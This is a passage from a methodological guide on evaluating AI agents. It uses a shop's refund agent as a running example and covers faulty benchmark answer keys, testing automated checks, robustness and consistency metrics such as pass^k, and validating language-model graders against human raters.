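- low-coverage tests, which don't fully check the feature, so incomplete work can pass

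Low test coverage causes false passes, while the other faults mostly cause false fails. The reviews also disagreed most about low coverage, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. False passes may be harder to notice because no failed attempt prompts anyone to look. According to OpenAI, developers wrote many of the strict tests to confirm one particular change, not to define what every correct solution must do.

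The best models had by then reached 80.3% on the public tasks. If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model with that score had passed broken tasks that made up at least a tenth of the benchmark, through weak tests, lucky guesses or memory of the original code. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Ganhotra (2026) objects in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task, so others cannot recalculate scores on the sound ones. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit that judged 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable, some because the tests required exact class names. That range is lower than OpenAI's estimate, but it does not count tasks that were too easy to pass.

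The errors that Cuadron and colleagues list in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks are closer to the ones the shop might make. One answer key required the agent to issue a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, although the airline's policy allowed this only if the customer changed or cancelled the booking. An agent that obeyed the policy therefore failed. Another key passed a booking with no checked bags but failed the same booking with three free bags, even though both were valid. In 31 of the 50 tasks, the customer's instructions also lacked necessary detail. A simulated customer might ask to pay with "the credit card" when the account held two, and only one choice would pass.

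After the team corrected the keys and the instructions, GPT-5's score rose from 45.3% to 78.9% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 51.3% to 72.1%. This put GPT-5 ahead, though with only 50 tasks, the gaps of six or seven points between the models could be partly chance. In *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025), just leaving out the tasks with wrong keys raised one GPT-4o agent's score from 42.4% to 55.3%.

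The errors also distorted measurements of calibration, which is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent after each task how confident it was, from 0 to 100. They grouped the tasks by confidence, measured the gap between average confidence and actual success in each group, and subtracted the weighted average gap from 1. An agent that is 90% confident on each of 50 tasks and gets 45 right has a perfect calibration score of 1. If a faulty answer key rejects 15 of those correct results, the agent wrongly appears overconfident, because its measured success rate falls to 60% and its calibration score to 0.70.

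When Rabanser and colleagues removed the 24 tasks, calibration improved more clearly than other aspects of reliability, while consistency and robustness did not improve dependably. The best calibration score is 0.74 on Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* leaderboard and 0.93 on its *τ-bench (airline, clean)* leaderboard. The difference is only a rough guide to the size of the effect, because Princeton may not have updated the two leaderboards at the same time. Part of the improvement could also come from losing difficult tasks, since removing any task that an overconfident agent usually fails brings the agent's success rate closer to its confidence.

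### Testing the checks

Before using a check, the shop should run it on results whose correct verdict is already known. These should include ordinary good results, bad results, and unusual but valid ones.

Staff can produce the good results by completing items themselves with the agent's tools, which also shows whether each item is possible. For *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a customer-service benchmark, a person attempted selected tasks that every model had failed, and completed them. A manual review of all 580 tasks found 101 that needed correction, so the shop should expect to find errors in its own items.

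An engineer can make bad results by changing one detail of a good result, such as the amount, the order number or the position of the identity check. The set should also include a run in which the agent did nothing and one in which it only claimed to have paid. Zhang and colleagues used a similar method on customer-service tasks, removing the last data-changing action from an agent's run.

The unusual but valid results take the most thought. For example, a customer may have paid for the kettle with a £15 gift card and £25 on a bank card, so the correct refund is two payments. Someone other than the check's author should supply some of these cases, because the author is likely to repeat the assumptions already in the code. Checks written by language models have the same problem. Across the 19 models that Yin and colleagues compared in a common setup, the checks rejected 79% to 96% of invalid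 results but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. In the cases they analysed, most of the wrongly rejected results came from checks that rejected everything, which would get a perfect score if tested only on invalid results.

The shop then counts the errors in each group. For a first version of the refund check, the results might be:

| Results given to the check | Number | Accepted | Errors |
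|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary good | 40 | 40 | none |
| Unusual but valid | 40 | 34 | 6 false fails |
| Known bad | 80 | 4 | 4 false passes |

The engineers read the errors and find that the six false fails all involved split payments, while the four false passes were refunds of the right amount against the wrong order. They can easily fix both faults by having the check add up the payments and compare the order number.

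These rates come from a deliberately difficult mixture, so they don't predict how often the check will be wrong in normal use. But even a fairly accurate check can shift the score. Suppose the agent handles 184 of 200 conversations correctly, and the check wrongly rejects 5% of good results and wrongly accepts 5% of bad ones. With about nine false fails and one false pass, the reported pass rate will be 88% instead of 92%. The false pass barely changes the percentage, but it may hide a failure that should have blocked the release, such as the late refund.

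The engineers should also test whether their collection of cases is good enough. Yin and colleagues change one condition in a check and require at least one case to get a different verdict. If the shop removes the comparison of order numbers and every verdict stays the same, the collection contains no refund against a wrong order. They also found faulty official checks in all 37 tasks they had taken from the benchmark Terminal-Bench. In 35 of those tasks, the check counted skipped tests as passes. A known bad result that caused tests to be skipped would have exposed this fault.

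Finally, someone should compare the check's verdicts on real runs with their own. *DocOps* (2026), a benchmark for agents that edit documents, reports that people agreed with its checks on 122 of 128 verdicts. The other six were three false passes and three false fails. The checks also caught 174 of 180 faults planted in finished documents. When a person and a check disagree, either may be wrong, so the shop should settle the case from its refund policy and add it to the collection. The engineers can rerun the collection whenever they change the check, the policy or the database structure.

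## Designing robustness tests and choosing their metrics

The shop now has 200 test items and graders that it has tried on known results. In most of the items, the customer types carefully, the order-lookup tool responds immediately and any photo of the damage is sharp. A robustness test runs the same items with one of these conditions changed and measures how much worse the agent does.

A robustness test takes five steps. The shop lists the changes it expects in use, generates changed versions of its items, confirms that each item's correct answer still applies after the change, runs the original and changed versions, and computes a metric. In ISO/IEC's 2021 report on neural networks, TR 24029-1, testers also state a goal before these steps and decide afterward whether the system met it. If it didn't, they go back to an earlier step, for example to add a metric or plan the tests again.

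### Stating the goal and listing the changes

"The agent must cope with unusual messages" is too vague to test. ISO/IEC makes the same point about the goal of robustness to unfamiliar inputs, since a neural network may fully meet that goal for unfamiliar inputs on its subject but completely fail it for inputs on a different subject. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) say that a testable claim must name the system, the behavior it must maintain, the conditions and the acceptance criterion. They also warn that evidence about one kind of change does not establish robustness to another.

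The shop might write: "When customers misspell words or write in fragments, the refund agent passes at least 95% as many items as it does with the original messages, and makes no late refunds."

The support log is a good place to find changes worth testing, because it shows how customers really write. Records of past breakdowns show which tools fail and how. Changes can also come from other companies, such as a payment provider that renames a field. Owotogbe and colleagues asked 128 practitioners to rate 43 requirements drawn from the research literature, and the practitioners pointed out a missing requirement about external components and suppliers.

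The list will have more changes than the budget can cover, so the shop has to weigh both how often each change happens and how much harm it could do. Fragmentary messages may arrive every few minutes. The payment tool may fail after paying only twice a year, but each failure can cost the shop a double refund.

### Measuring, observing and proving

ISO/IEC divides methods for assessing robustness into statistical, empirical and formal methods. A statistical method measures performance on a reference dataset and then on a dataset that represents the change being tested. If the drop in performance is small enough, the system counts as robust. Statistical methods are the usual approach, and all the metrics below are statistical.

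Empirical methods rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement. The shop could send 2% of its customers to the new agent for a week while experienced staff read the conversations. They might notice a problem nobody had thought to list. Other staff might judge the same conversations differently, so ISO/IEC recommends combining such evidence with statistical measurement.

A formal method proves that a property holds for every input within a stated range. For a photo that a model labels "cracked kettle", it might prove that the label stays the same as long as no pixel's brightness changes by more than 2%. In symbols, f(x′) = f(x) for every photo x′ whose pixels are all within ε of those in the original photo x, where f is the model and ε is the bound. Testing cannot establish this because it would have to try every allowed version of the photo, and even a photo with only 1,000 pixels,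 each limited to three values, would have 3¹⁰⁰⁰ versions.

The guarantee covers only changes to this one photo, a limitation that Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), points out in its guide to robustness. The changes must also fall within the bound, so the guarantee may not apply if the customer tilts the camera. If the original label was wrong, the proof shows that it will stay wrong within the bound.

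Formal methods rarely scale to large models because exact calculation takes too much computation and faster approximations are too loose. A common shortcut is to replace each number in the network with a range and work out the possible range of the output. Suppose part of a network computes 2x − x, where x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the label holds as long as the result stays above 0.3. The result equals x, so it never falls below 0.4. But a method that tracks only ranges finds that 2x lies between 0.8 and 1.2, subtracts a number between 0.4 and 0.6, and gets anything from 0.2 to 0.8. It cannot rule out results below 0.3, so it fails to prove that the label holds, even though it does. In a deep network, this looseness can build up from layer to layer. According to AESIA, such methods can process millions of neurons per second but are imprecise, while more precise ones do not scale to large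 networks.

A shop that rents the model behind its refund agent can't use the more precise methods, because they need the model's internal parameters. Text also has no convenient equivalent of "within 2%", since deleting the word "not" can reverse a request while a complete rewrite may leave its meaning unchanged. The shop can still get a firm guarantee from the ordinary code around the model. If the refund tool rejects every order more than 30 days old, no wording will get a late refund through it.

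### Generating the changes

Suppose the shop lets customers attach photos of damaged goods. A program can add noise by changing each pixel by a small random amount, or it can blur, darken or rotate the photo. AESIA also lists vibration, overexposed spots and water droplets on the lens. The tester should be able to set the strength of each change as a number. Almost any system can handle very slight blur and none can handle total blur, so the useful result is the strength at which performance starts to fall. At that strength, staff may also be unable to see the damage, in which case the system should ask for a better photo.

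Models with similar accuracy on a normal test set can differ greatly on altered inputs. AI Singapore's *Robustness Testing of AI Systems* compares two versions of a model that recognizes activities from the positions of a person's joints. Their accuracy on the normal test set was 65.3% and 64.3%. The team then ran a tool on each version for 5,000 rounds that mirrored the poses and searched for errors. It found 2,193 errors in the original and 94 in the version retrained with additional, altered data. The tool kept returning to inputs that had already caused errors, so these counts don't estimate how often either version would fail in use. AI Singapore notes that they also cover only one kind of change.

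For text, a language model can write the variations. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five rewordings of each task and stored them for reuse. They defined four styles, from mild changes such as synonyms to a "naturalistic" style with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. They used the naturalistic style for their main results. In customer-service tasks, they also instructed the simulated customer to keep writing in the new style, because otherwise only the first message would be in that style.

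Changing words at random takes less work. AESIA describes a system that detects false reports. Its testers replace 5% of the words in each report with words from a general list. That is ten words in a 200-word report, and replacing one of them might change whether the report is true.

Changing data formats tests whether the agent depends on details that another company could alter. Rabanser and colleagues changed the field `flight_number` to `flightNumber`, rewrote 14:00:00 as 2:00 PM and wrapped the whole reply in an extra layer. They also renamed the inputs that tools expect, then translated the agent's calls back before running them, so the underlying database stayed the same.

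The test harness injects faults by intercepting the agent's tool calls and making some of them fail. Rabanser and colleagues gave each call a 20% chance of a fault. Of these faults, 30% were timeouts, 25% server errors, 20% rejections for sending too many requests and 15% connection failures. The rest were incomplete, malformed or empty replies. The shop should also decide what it expects of the agent when a tool never recovers. An agent that cannot reach the payment system should tell the customer and pass the case to staff, and that response has to count as a pass for the test item.

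Deliberate attacks need separate tests and a separate score. Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish robustness against attacks from robustness to natural changes such as blur. Testing against attacks also requires a threat model, a set of assumptions about what an attacker knows and can do. Testing with a fixed set of attacks overstates security against attackers who adapt to the defenses. Rabanser and colleagues left attacks out of their study, so a high robustness score on their metrics is not evidence of security.

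### Confirming that the right answer is unchanged

A rewording that alters the request makes a good agent look fragile. Rabanser and colleagues print an example in which a traveler originally has "3 checked bags". In one rewording, the traveler has "a few bags with me---three total", which could mean hand luggage. An agent that books no checked bags might then fail the item through no fault of its own. (This rewording is in their "strong" style, which they did not use for the main results.)

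Format changes can do the same. If the shop's order tool starts to return 2 March 2026 as 02/03/2026, the agent may read it as 3 February. On 14 March, it would then calculate that the kettle is 39 days old and refuse a refund the customer is owed. "2 Mar 2026" is a fairer test because it changes the format without losing information. The ambiguous date is worth testing only if a supplier might really send it, and an agent that checks which date is meant should then pass.

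A member of staff can check the rewordings by reading each one without seeing the original and writing down the result that the shop's policy requires. If this differs from the item's expected result, the shop should drop the rewording or give it its own expected result. Five rewordings of each of 200 items make 1,000 messages, which take a little over eight hours to check at 30 seconds each.

If there isn't time to read every rewording, checking a random sample is better than checking only the ones the agent failed. Checking only failures removes the faulty items that lowered the agent's score but keeps those it happened to pass, which inflates the score.

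Even simple tasks can have many faulty items. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of questions that are easy for people, grouped into families of closely related variants. They audited 251 families and removed 115 because of ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers, grading problems or variants that changed the task. A variant could have a different answer from the original if the task followed the same logic, so each variant needed its own reference answer.

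### Measuring performance under change

The original and changed versions should run on the same items, with the same model and settings, and with one condition changed at a time. Suppose the shop is considering a cheaper model for its agent. With the original messages, the agent passes 160 of 200 items, or 80%. With five rewordings of each message, it passes 150, 147, 145, 140 and 138 items, an average of 144, or 72%.

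**Accuracy under change**, A′, is the share of changed items that the agent passes, here 144/200, or 72%. The shop can use it to estimate how the agent will do with customers who write like this.

**The ratio to baseline** is A′/A, where A is the accuracy on the original items. Here it is 0.72/0.80 = 0.90, so the agent keeps 90% of its accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues cap the ratio at 1, so an agent gets no extra credit for doing better on the changed version.

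The ratio should always appear next to the baseline accuracy, because an agent that completes few tasks has few successes to lose and can still get a high ratio. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2*, a page of results for that model, reports an accuracy of 60.3% on the airline tasks of τ-bench and a rewording ratio of 0.872. Multiplying the two shows that the model still completed about 53% of the reworded tasks. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* reports a perfect ratio of 1.000 for that much older model, but its accuracy was 20.5%, and the ratio means only that rewording did not push accuracy below that level.

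The ratio also lets gains cancel losses. If one rewording made 30 passing items fail and 14 failing items pass, the number of passes would fall by only 16. An engineer looking for weaknesses should read all 30 new failures.

**The worst case over variants** is the share of items for which the agent passes every version. Suppose the agent passes 110 of 200 items under all five wordings. The worst-case score is then 55%, although the agent passes 72% of reworded items on average. For the other 90 items, whether a customer gets the right outcome may depend on how they phrase the request.

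This metric falls as the number of variants grows, so a score based on five wordings is not comparable with one based on ten. It also reflects failures that have nothing to do with wording. To separate these, the shop can run each original message five times and count the items that pass every time. If 130 of the 200 items do, then 70 fail at least once with no change in wording, and rewording lowers the count by only another 20, to 110.

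### Measuring consistency over repeated runs

**Outcome consistency** measures how similar an agent's results are across repeated attempts at the same item. If p is the share of runs in which the agent passes an item, the item's score is (2p − 1)², and the metric is the average score over all items. An item scores 1 if the agent always passes or always fails it, and 0 if the agent passes it half the time. The formula divides the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), by its maximum value, 0.25, and subtracts that from 1.

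Two agents can both pass 80% of their runs but differ in consistency. One always passes the same 160 items and always fails the other 40, so its consistency is 1. The other passes each item 80% of the time, so its consistency is (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36. If the first agent's 40 failures have something in common, such as split payments, the shop can send those cases to staff while engineers fix the problem. With the second agent, every customer has a one in five chance of a failure. Princeton University makes this argument in its comment to NIST and asks for reports to show how each task's results vary between runs.

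An agent that fails every item has a consistency of 1, so consistency does not measure quality. On the two Princeton pages, GPT-5.2 has an outcome consistency of 0.795 and Claude 3 Haiku 0.761, although GPT-5.2 is almost three times as accurate. The score also depends on the number of runs. An agent with an even chance of passing each item should score 0, but five runs cannot split evenly, so its average score will be 0.2. Scores are therefore comparable only between agents that had the same number of runs.

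**pass@k** is the chance that at least one of k attempts passes, while **pass^k** is the chance that all k pass. Suppose the shop runs an item n times and c of the runs pass. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n, then:

- pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

If an item passes in five of six runs, there are 15 ways to choose four of the six, and five of them leave out the failed run. So pass^4 is 5/15, or 0.33. With only one failure, any four runs include a pass, so pass@4 is 1. Raising the pass rate to the fourth power gives 0.48, but on average that shortcut overstates the agent's true chance of passing four times in a row. The shop averages the results over all its items.

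The two agents with 80% accuracy score differently on these metrics. The consistent one scores 0.80 on both pass@k and pass^k for any k. The one with an 80% chance of passing each item scores 0.9997 on pass@5 and 0.33 on pass^5.

pass@k makes sense when something can check the attempts and keep a good one, as when a programmer asks for five solutions and runs tests on each. The refund agent pays real money at the first attempt, so pass^k is more relevant. It estimates the chance that k customers with the same problem will all get the right outcome.

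### How 15 models did on twelve metrics

Rabanser and colleagues applied several of these measures in the study already mentioned, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They propose twelve metrics in four groups:

| Group | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p − 1)² |
| | Mix of actions | How similar the proportions of each type of action are between runs |
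| | Order of actions | 1 minus the share of steps to edit to turn one run's sequence into another's |
| | Resources | A score that falls as cost, time and number of calls vary more between runs |
| Robustness | Tool faults | Ratio to baseline, capped at 1 |
| | Changed formats | Ratio to baseline, capped at 1 |
| | Rewording | Ratio to baseline, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and success rate |
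| | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the violations, among tasks that had any |

An overall reliability score averages the first three groups. It excludes safety because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% would still have a high average.

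OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the 15 models between March 2024 and May 2026. The researchers used 165 GAIA tasks, which involve web searches and work with files, and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that remained after those with known errors were removed. They ran each task five times normally and also tested each agent with rewordings, changed formats and faults.

Accuracy rose steadily over those two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low, and agents tended to choose similar actions from run to run but carry them out in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. They also note that a weak agent can be consistent by failing every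 time, which probably explains some of the consistency on harder tasks.

In the robustness tests, most models scored close to 1 with faults and changed formats, but their scores with rewordings varied widely. Most of the strongest models lost little accuracy from rewording on τ-bench, but several lost much more on GAIA. The researchers attribute this to the customer-service agent on τ-bench having only a few possible actions, so it often takes the same one even after a slight misreading. On GAIA, the agent may start a different web search and move further from the answer at each step.

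The result for faults may partly reflect how the test worked. In the paper's pseudocode, the software that injected a fault then retried the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. A fault would reach the agent only if all three retries failed, which happens 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). With faults on 20% of calls, only about 2% of calls would fail after the retries, and an agent that made ten calls would see no failures in about four runs out of five. According to the paper's description, the agent may do the retrying, which would make the test harder. If the pseudocode is right, the agents had few faults to handle, whereas every task in the rewording test was reworded.

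The rewordings are also in some doubt, because the automatic screening removed stray formatting and discarded rewordings of fewer than ten characters but would not catch a change of meaning. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from faulty rewordings. Sensitivity to wording still looks like a weakness, since it varied so much between models, but the study is weaker evidence that agents can handle unreliable tools. A team that runs its own fault test should record how many faults reach the agent and report the pass rate for those runs separately.

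The researchers name other limits. They used two benchmarks, with only one agent design for each, and had a language model judge safety. Setting the temperature to zero may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. Each of the 26 τ-bench tasks is also worth almost four percentage points.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Newer models can still be unreliable on tasks much simpler than booking flights. In November 2026, Kelly and colleagues at Google published a benchmark of 544 questions in 136 families of four. One task is to count the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. For every family, at least three of four people answered the original question correctly.

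The team tested 18 models and ran each question six times. Under their strictest metric, a model must pass four runs of each of the four questions in a family, 16 passes in all. They calculate it by multiplying the four questions' pass^4 scores. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try but averaged 86% on this metric. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. The weakest of the 18 models scored 68.7% on a single try and 18.6% on this metric.

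Failures cluster on a few questions, so the drop from 97% to 86% does not measure randomness. If a model had an independent 97% chance of passing each run, it would pass 16 in a row only about 61% of the time, much lower than the actual 86%. GPT-6.2 Astra's single-try score is 97.8% and its pass^4 on individual questions is 97.5%, so it fails nearly the same questions every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed in all six runs, and the rest from questions that it failed only sometimes.

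The variants exposed failures that repeating the original question would have missed. When one of the 12 best models failed anywhere in a family, it usually failed only one of the four questions and passed the other three in every run. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but rarely failed the other three questions. That variant had passed a manual check for ambiguity. The refund agent could have a similar weakness, and the shop might not find it by running the same kettle message 50 times.

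A strict metric also magnifies small differences. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind when all 16 runs had to pass. Part of the larger gap came from refusals, which the researchers counted as failures. Claude Opus 5.5 refused in 1.6% of runs, which lowered its strict score by 4.4 points. The shop should decide before testing whether a refusal or a crashed run counts against the agent, because a single one can make a whole family fail under a strict metric.

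More reasoning before answering also raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's single-try accuracy from 79.3% to 91.7%, and its strict score from 35.3% to 67.6%. Extra reasoning helped much less with images, and visual perception errors made up 73% of all wrong answers. A shop that tests its agent at a high reasoning setting and then runs it at a low one to save money could get a far less reliable agent than the one it tested.

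These scores do not measure how often models fail at everyday tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in a trial group had failed it. However, 16 of the 18 models they later tested came out after they had finished collecting questions. The human results cover only the original question in each family. Comparing success on a single try with repeated success is still useful, because both figures come from the same questions and runs.

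### Choosing the metrics

For the refund agent, accuracy under change and the ratio to baseline are enough for most changes on the shop's list. pass^5 on the original messages would measure how dependable the agent is when nothing changes. The worst case over wordings takes more runs, so the shop could keep it for items where a mistake does the most harm, such as those at the 30-day limit. All these figures have a margin of error that depends on the number of items and runs.

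The figures below are for 200 items, with five runs per item for metrics that need repeated runs. You can calculate outcome consistency, pass@k and pass^k from the same 1,000 runs of the original messages.

| Metric | What it shows | What it hides | Cost in runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under change | How often the agent succeeds in the new conditions | Whether the change caused the failures | 200 for each variant |
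| Ratio to baseline | How much of its performance the agent keeps | A poor baseline, and gains that cancel losses | 200 for each variant, plus at least 200 for the baseline |
| Worst case over variants | How many items pass in every version tried | Whether wording or chance caused a failure | 1,000 for five wordings, plus 1,000 identical runs for comparison |
| Outcome consistency | Whether an item gets the same result each time | Whether that result is right | 1,000 |
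| pass@k | Whether the agent can succeed within k attempts | The failures along the way | 1,000 for k up to 5 |
| pass^k | Whether the agent succeeds in all k attempts | Whether it fails a few items always or many items sometimes | 1,000 for k up to 5 |
| pass^k over a family of variants | Whether the agent succeeds every time on every variant | Whether repetition or variation caused the drop | 4,800 for four variants with six runs each |

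## Using a language model as grader and checking it against people

The shop used a language model to grade replies on two of its eight requirements, accurate explanations and suitable tone, because code could not check them. A model can grade a thousand replies in the time a person takes to grade a few, but the shop can't know how often the model is wrong until people have graded some of the same replies.

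The shop can check a grader against people in seven steps. It writes a rubric, has experts apply it separately, and settles on a label for each reply. It then uses part of the labelled set to choose a grader and its prompt, and tests that grader on the rest. Finally, it corrects the scores it reports and repeats the check whenever the model changes. The example below uses the requirement that explanations be accurate.

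### Writing the rubric

"Is the explanation accurate?" leaves too much to whoever is grading. The shop could ask four yes-or-no questions instead:

- Does everything the reply states about the order match the order record?
- Does everything it states about the policy match the policy in force that day?
- Is the reason it gives the one that decided the case?
- Does it answer what the customer asked?

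A reply passes if all four answers are yes.

The rubric also needs decisions on borderline cases. If the agent writes "our limit is about a month", someone has to decide whether that is accurate enough for a 30-day rule. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Forum AI builds graders for AI-written news. Forum AI interviews experts about particular AI outputs instead of general principles, and turns their reasoning into named rules with passing and failing examples.

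Asking the grader each question in a separate request can help. When a person or a model scores several qualities at once, a general impression tends to influence all the scores, which researchers call a halo effect. Sunkavalli (2026) tested separate requests with six cheap models in *LLM Judges as Raters*, an audit of models that grade student essays. The halo effect fell by about half, but each essay took five requests instead of one.

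### Having experts apply it separately

Two staff members who did not write the rubric now grade the same replies without seeing each other's verdicts or the model's. Their agreement rate can be misleading, because two graders who each pass 90% of replies at random will still agree on about 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each person passes a reply. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the two people above agreed on 90% of replies, kappa would be (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or only 0.44. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that also works with more than two graders and with scores on a scale.

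Forum AI aims for an agreement score (alpha) of at least 0.67 between experts. Two experts reached 0.83 when sorting news sources into six types, 0.72 when judging whether a reply was neutral, and only 0.65 when judging which way a biased reply leaned. When agreement falls short, senior experts look for a pattern in the disagreements and rewrite the unclear rule. The shop should do the same before it tries any model as a grader.

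### Settling the labelled set

A senior member of staff then decides each reply on which the two disagreed, and that decision becomes the reply's label. The shop should also keep the original verdicts, because it will need to know how often people disagree when it judges the model.

Suppose staff draw 300 replies at random from one month of conversations. If two people each grade all 300 at three minutes per reply, the grading takes 30 hours in total. Staff could add known bad replies to study rare errors, but those should stay in a separate set so that the 300 still represent the month.

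The labelled replies should come from the agent itself. If staff wrote the good examples and a weak model wrote the bad ones, a grader could get most of them right by recognising the style. Some public label sets have a similar fault. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), simple predictors that used only surface features, such as length, reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public sets.

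### Choosing the grader and its prompt

The shop uses 100 of the 300 replies to compare models and prompts, and sets aside the other 200. During this stage it changes the prompt but not the labels or the rubric's meaning, because changing those might fit the standard to the model.

A public ranking isn't enough to choose a grader, because models rank differently on different benchmarks. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models as graders on three benchmarks, collecting about 541,000 judgments. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench, where the grader has to pick the reply people prefer, but twentieth on JudgeBench, where it has to pick the correct one. Eleven of the 21 models moved by at least four places between benchmarks. Some of this movement means little, because kappas on MT-Bench all lie between 0.38 and 0.51, so a tiny difference can move a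 model several places. On JudgeBench they range from 0.27 to 0.88, so the choice of model matters a great deal there.

Price is also a poor guide to accuracy. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested two models that return only a probability for each permitted answer. Three ordinary language models cost 16 to 357 times as much to run, but each of the two cheaper models was significantly less accurate in at most 6 of 27 comparisons.

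Examples of expert decisions can improve a grader considerably. In *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 105 researchers compare literature reviews written by people and by AI systems. Existing model graders' rankings of the systems had a correlation of only about 0.47 with the researchers' rankings. A grader that received examples of the researchers' choices reached about 0.78, roughly the level at which the researchers agreed with each other. The shop could put ten of its staff's verdicts, with their reasons, into the grader's prompt.

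A team can also use people's ratings to choose the grading criteria. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has a language model propose criteria and rubrics for a task, adds existing metrics from a library of 48, and uses regression to find the combination that best predicts people's ratings. Performance levelled off after about 80 ratings. The method was tested on product descriptions that people had marked as good or bad, using Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings match. It scored 0.38, compared with 0.27 for a plain model grader. Ignoring ties, it put two descriptions in the same order as people did 69% of the time, compared with 64% for the plain grader. (The paper gives its largest gain as 33.4%, although these figures imply about 40%.) The method was worse at predicting which code suggestions programmers would accept, with a tau of 0.15.

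Even such modest agreement can help improve a system. Ryan and colleagues fitted metrics to an airline agent's results on 25 tasks from τ-bench and used those metrics to tune the agent. Its success rate on 25 other tasks rose from 60% to 72%, compared with 68% when they tuned it on the benchmark's own scores. The experiment's labels came from the benchmark, so it doesn't show how well the method works when people disagree.

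Adding a second model grader helps less than expected because models often make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch examined the errors that one of their cheap models was most confident about. On those cases, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated its wrong answer, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. Sending uncertain cases from a cheap model to a larger one therefore saved money but raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single grader.

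### Testing the grader on the rest

The best of many prompts on 100 replies will owe some of its lead to luck, so the shop tests the chosen grader once on the 200 replies it put aside. Suppose the results are:

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff pass | 152 | 8 | 160 |
| Staff fail | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Total | 168 | 32 | 200 |

The grader agrees with staff on 176 of 200 replies, or 88%. That is only 8 percentage points better than a grader that passed every reply, because staff pass 80% of them. The grader passes 84%, so chance agreement is 0.80 × 0.84 + 0.20 × 0.16, or 0.704. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.88 − 0.704) / (1 − 0.704), or 0.59.

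The errors matter more to the shop than either figure. The grader wrongly fails 5% of good replies and wrongly passes 16 of the 40 bad ones, or 40%. With only 40 bad replies in the sample, the true rate of wrong passes could plausibly be from 26% to 55%. The shop would be unwise to let this grader approve a release by itself.

Norman and colleagues found a large gap between raw agreement and kappa for every model they tested, ranging from 33.8 to 41.3 points on MT-Bench. Chance explains only part of this gap, although they attribute it to chance. They put chance agreement on this benchmark at about one third, so raw agreement of 85% should give a kappa of about 0.78, but they report about 0.48. Their raw figures leave out comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. On RewardBench, which has no ties, the gap averages about 10 points, roughly what chance would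 produce. Their advice to report kappa is sound, but subtracting 40 points from every agreement figure would be a mistake.

A team that picks its grader only by correlation with human scores won't learn whether the grader is strict or lenient. Sunkavalli had 12 models grade 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. All 12 correlated about equally well with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, but the most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the most severe averaged 189 points below them. On a set of English essays, two trained people differed by about 1% of the scale on average, while the most lenient and most severe models differed by 15% to 33%.

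### Comparing the grader with the spread among people

Whether a kappa of 0.59 is good depends on how well people agree with each other. German law exams are a hard case because experienced markers often give the same answer very different grades. For *BenGER*, a benchmark of legal reasoning, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) had three reviewers grade each of 45 case solutions without knowing who wrote them. Fifteen were by people, 15 by people working with AI and 15 by AI alone. GPT-5.4-mini graded the same solutions with the same rubric.

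The model did well, with scores that correlated with the reviewers' average at 0.76 and a kappa of 0.60 on pass or fail. Its score for a typical solution was 10.8 points out of 100 away from that average, while the gap between the highest and lowest reviewer averaged 23.9 points. It was neither stricter nor more lenient than the reviewers overall, with an average difference of 0.01 points. The results were also similar on one of the study's main questions, how people who used AI compared with people who didn't. Those who used AI scored 15.7 points higher in the model's grading and about 14 points higher in the reviewers' grading of a smaller set.

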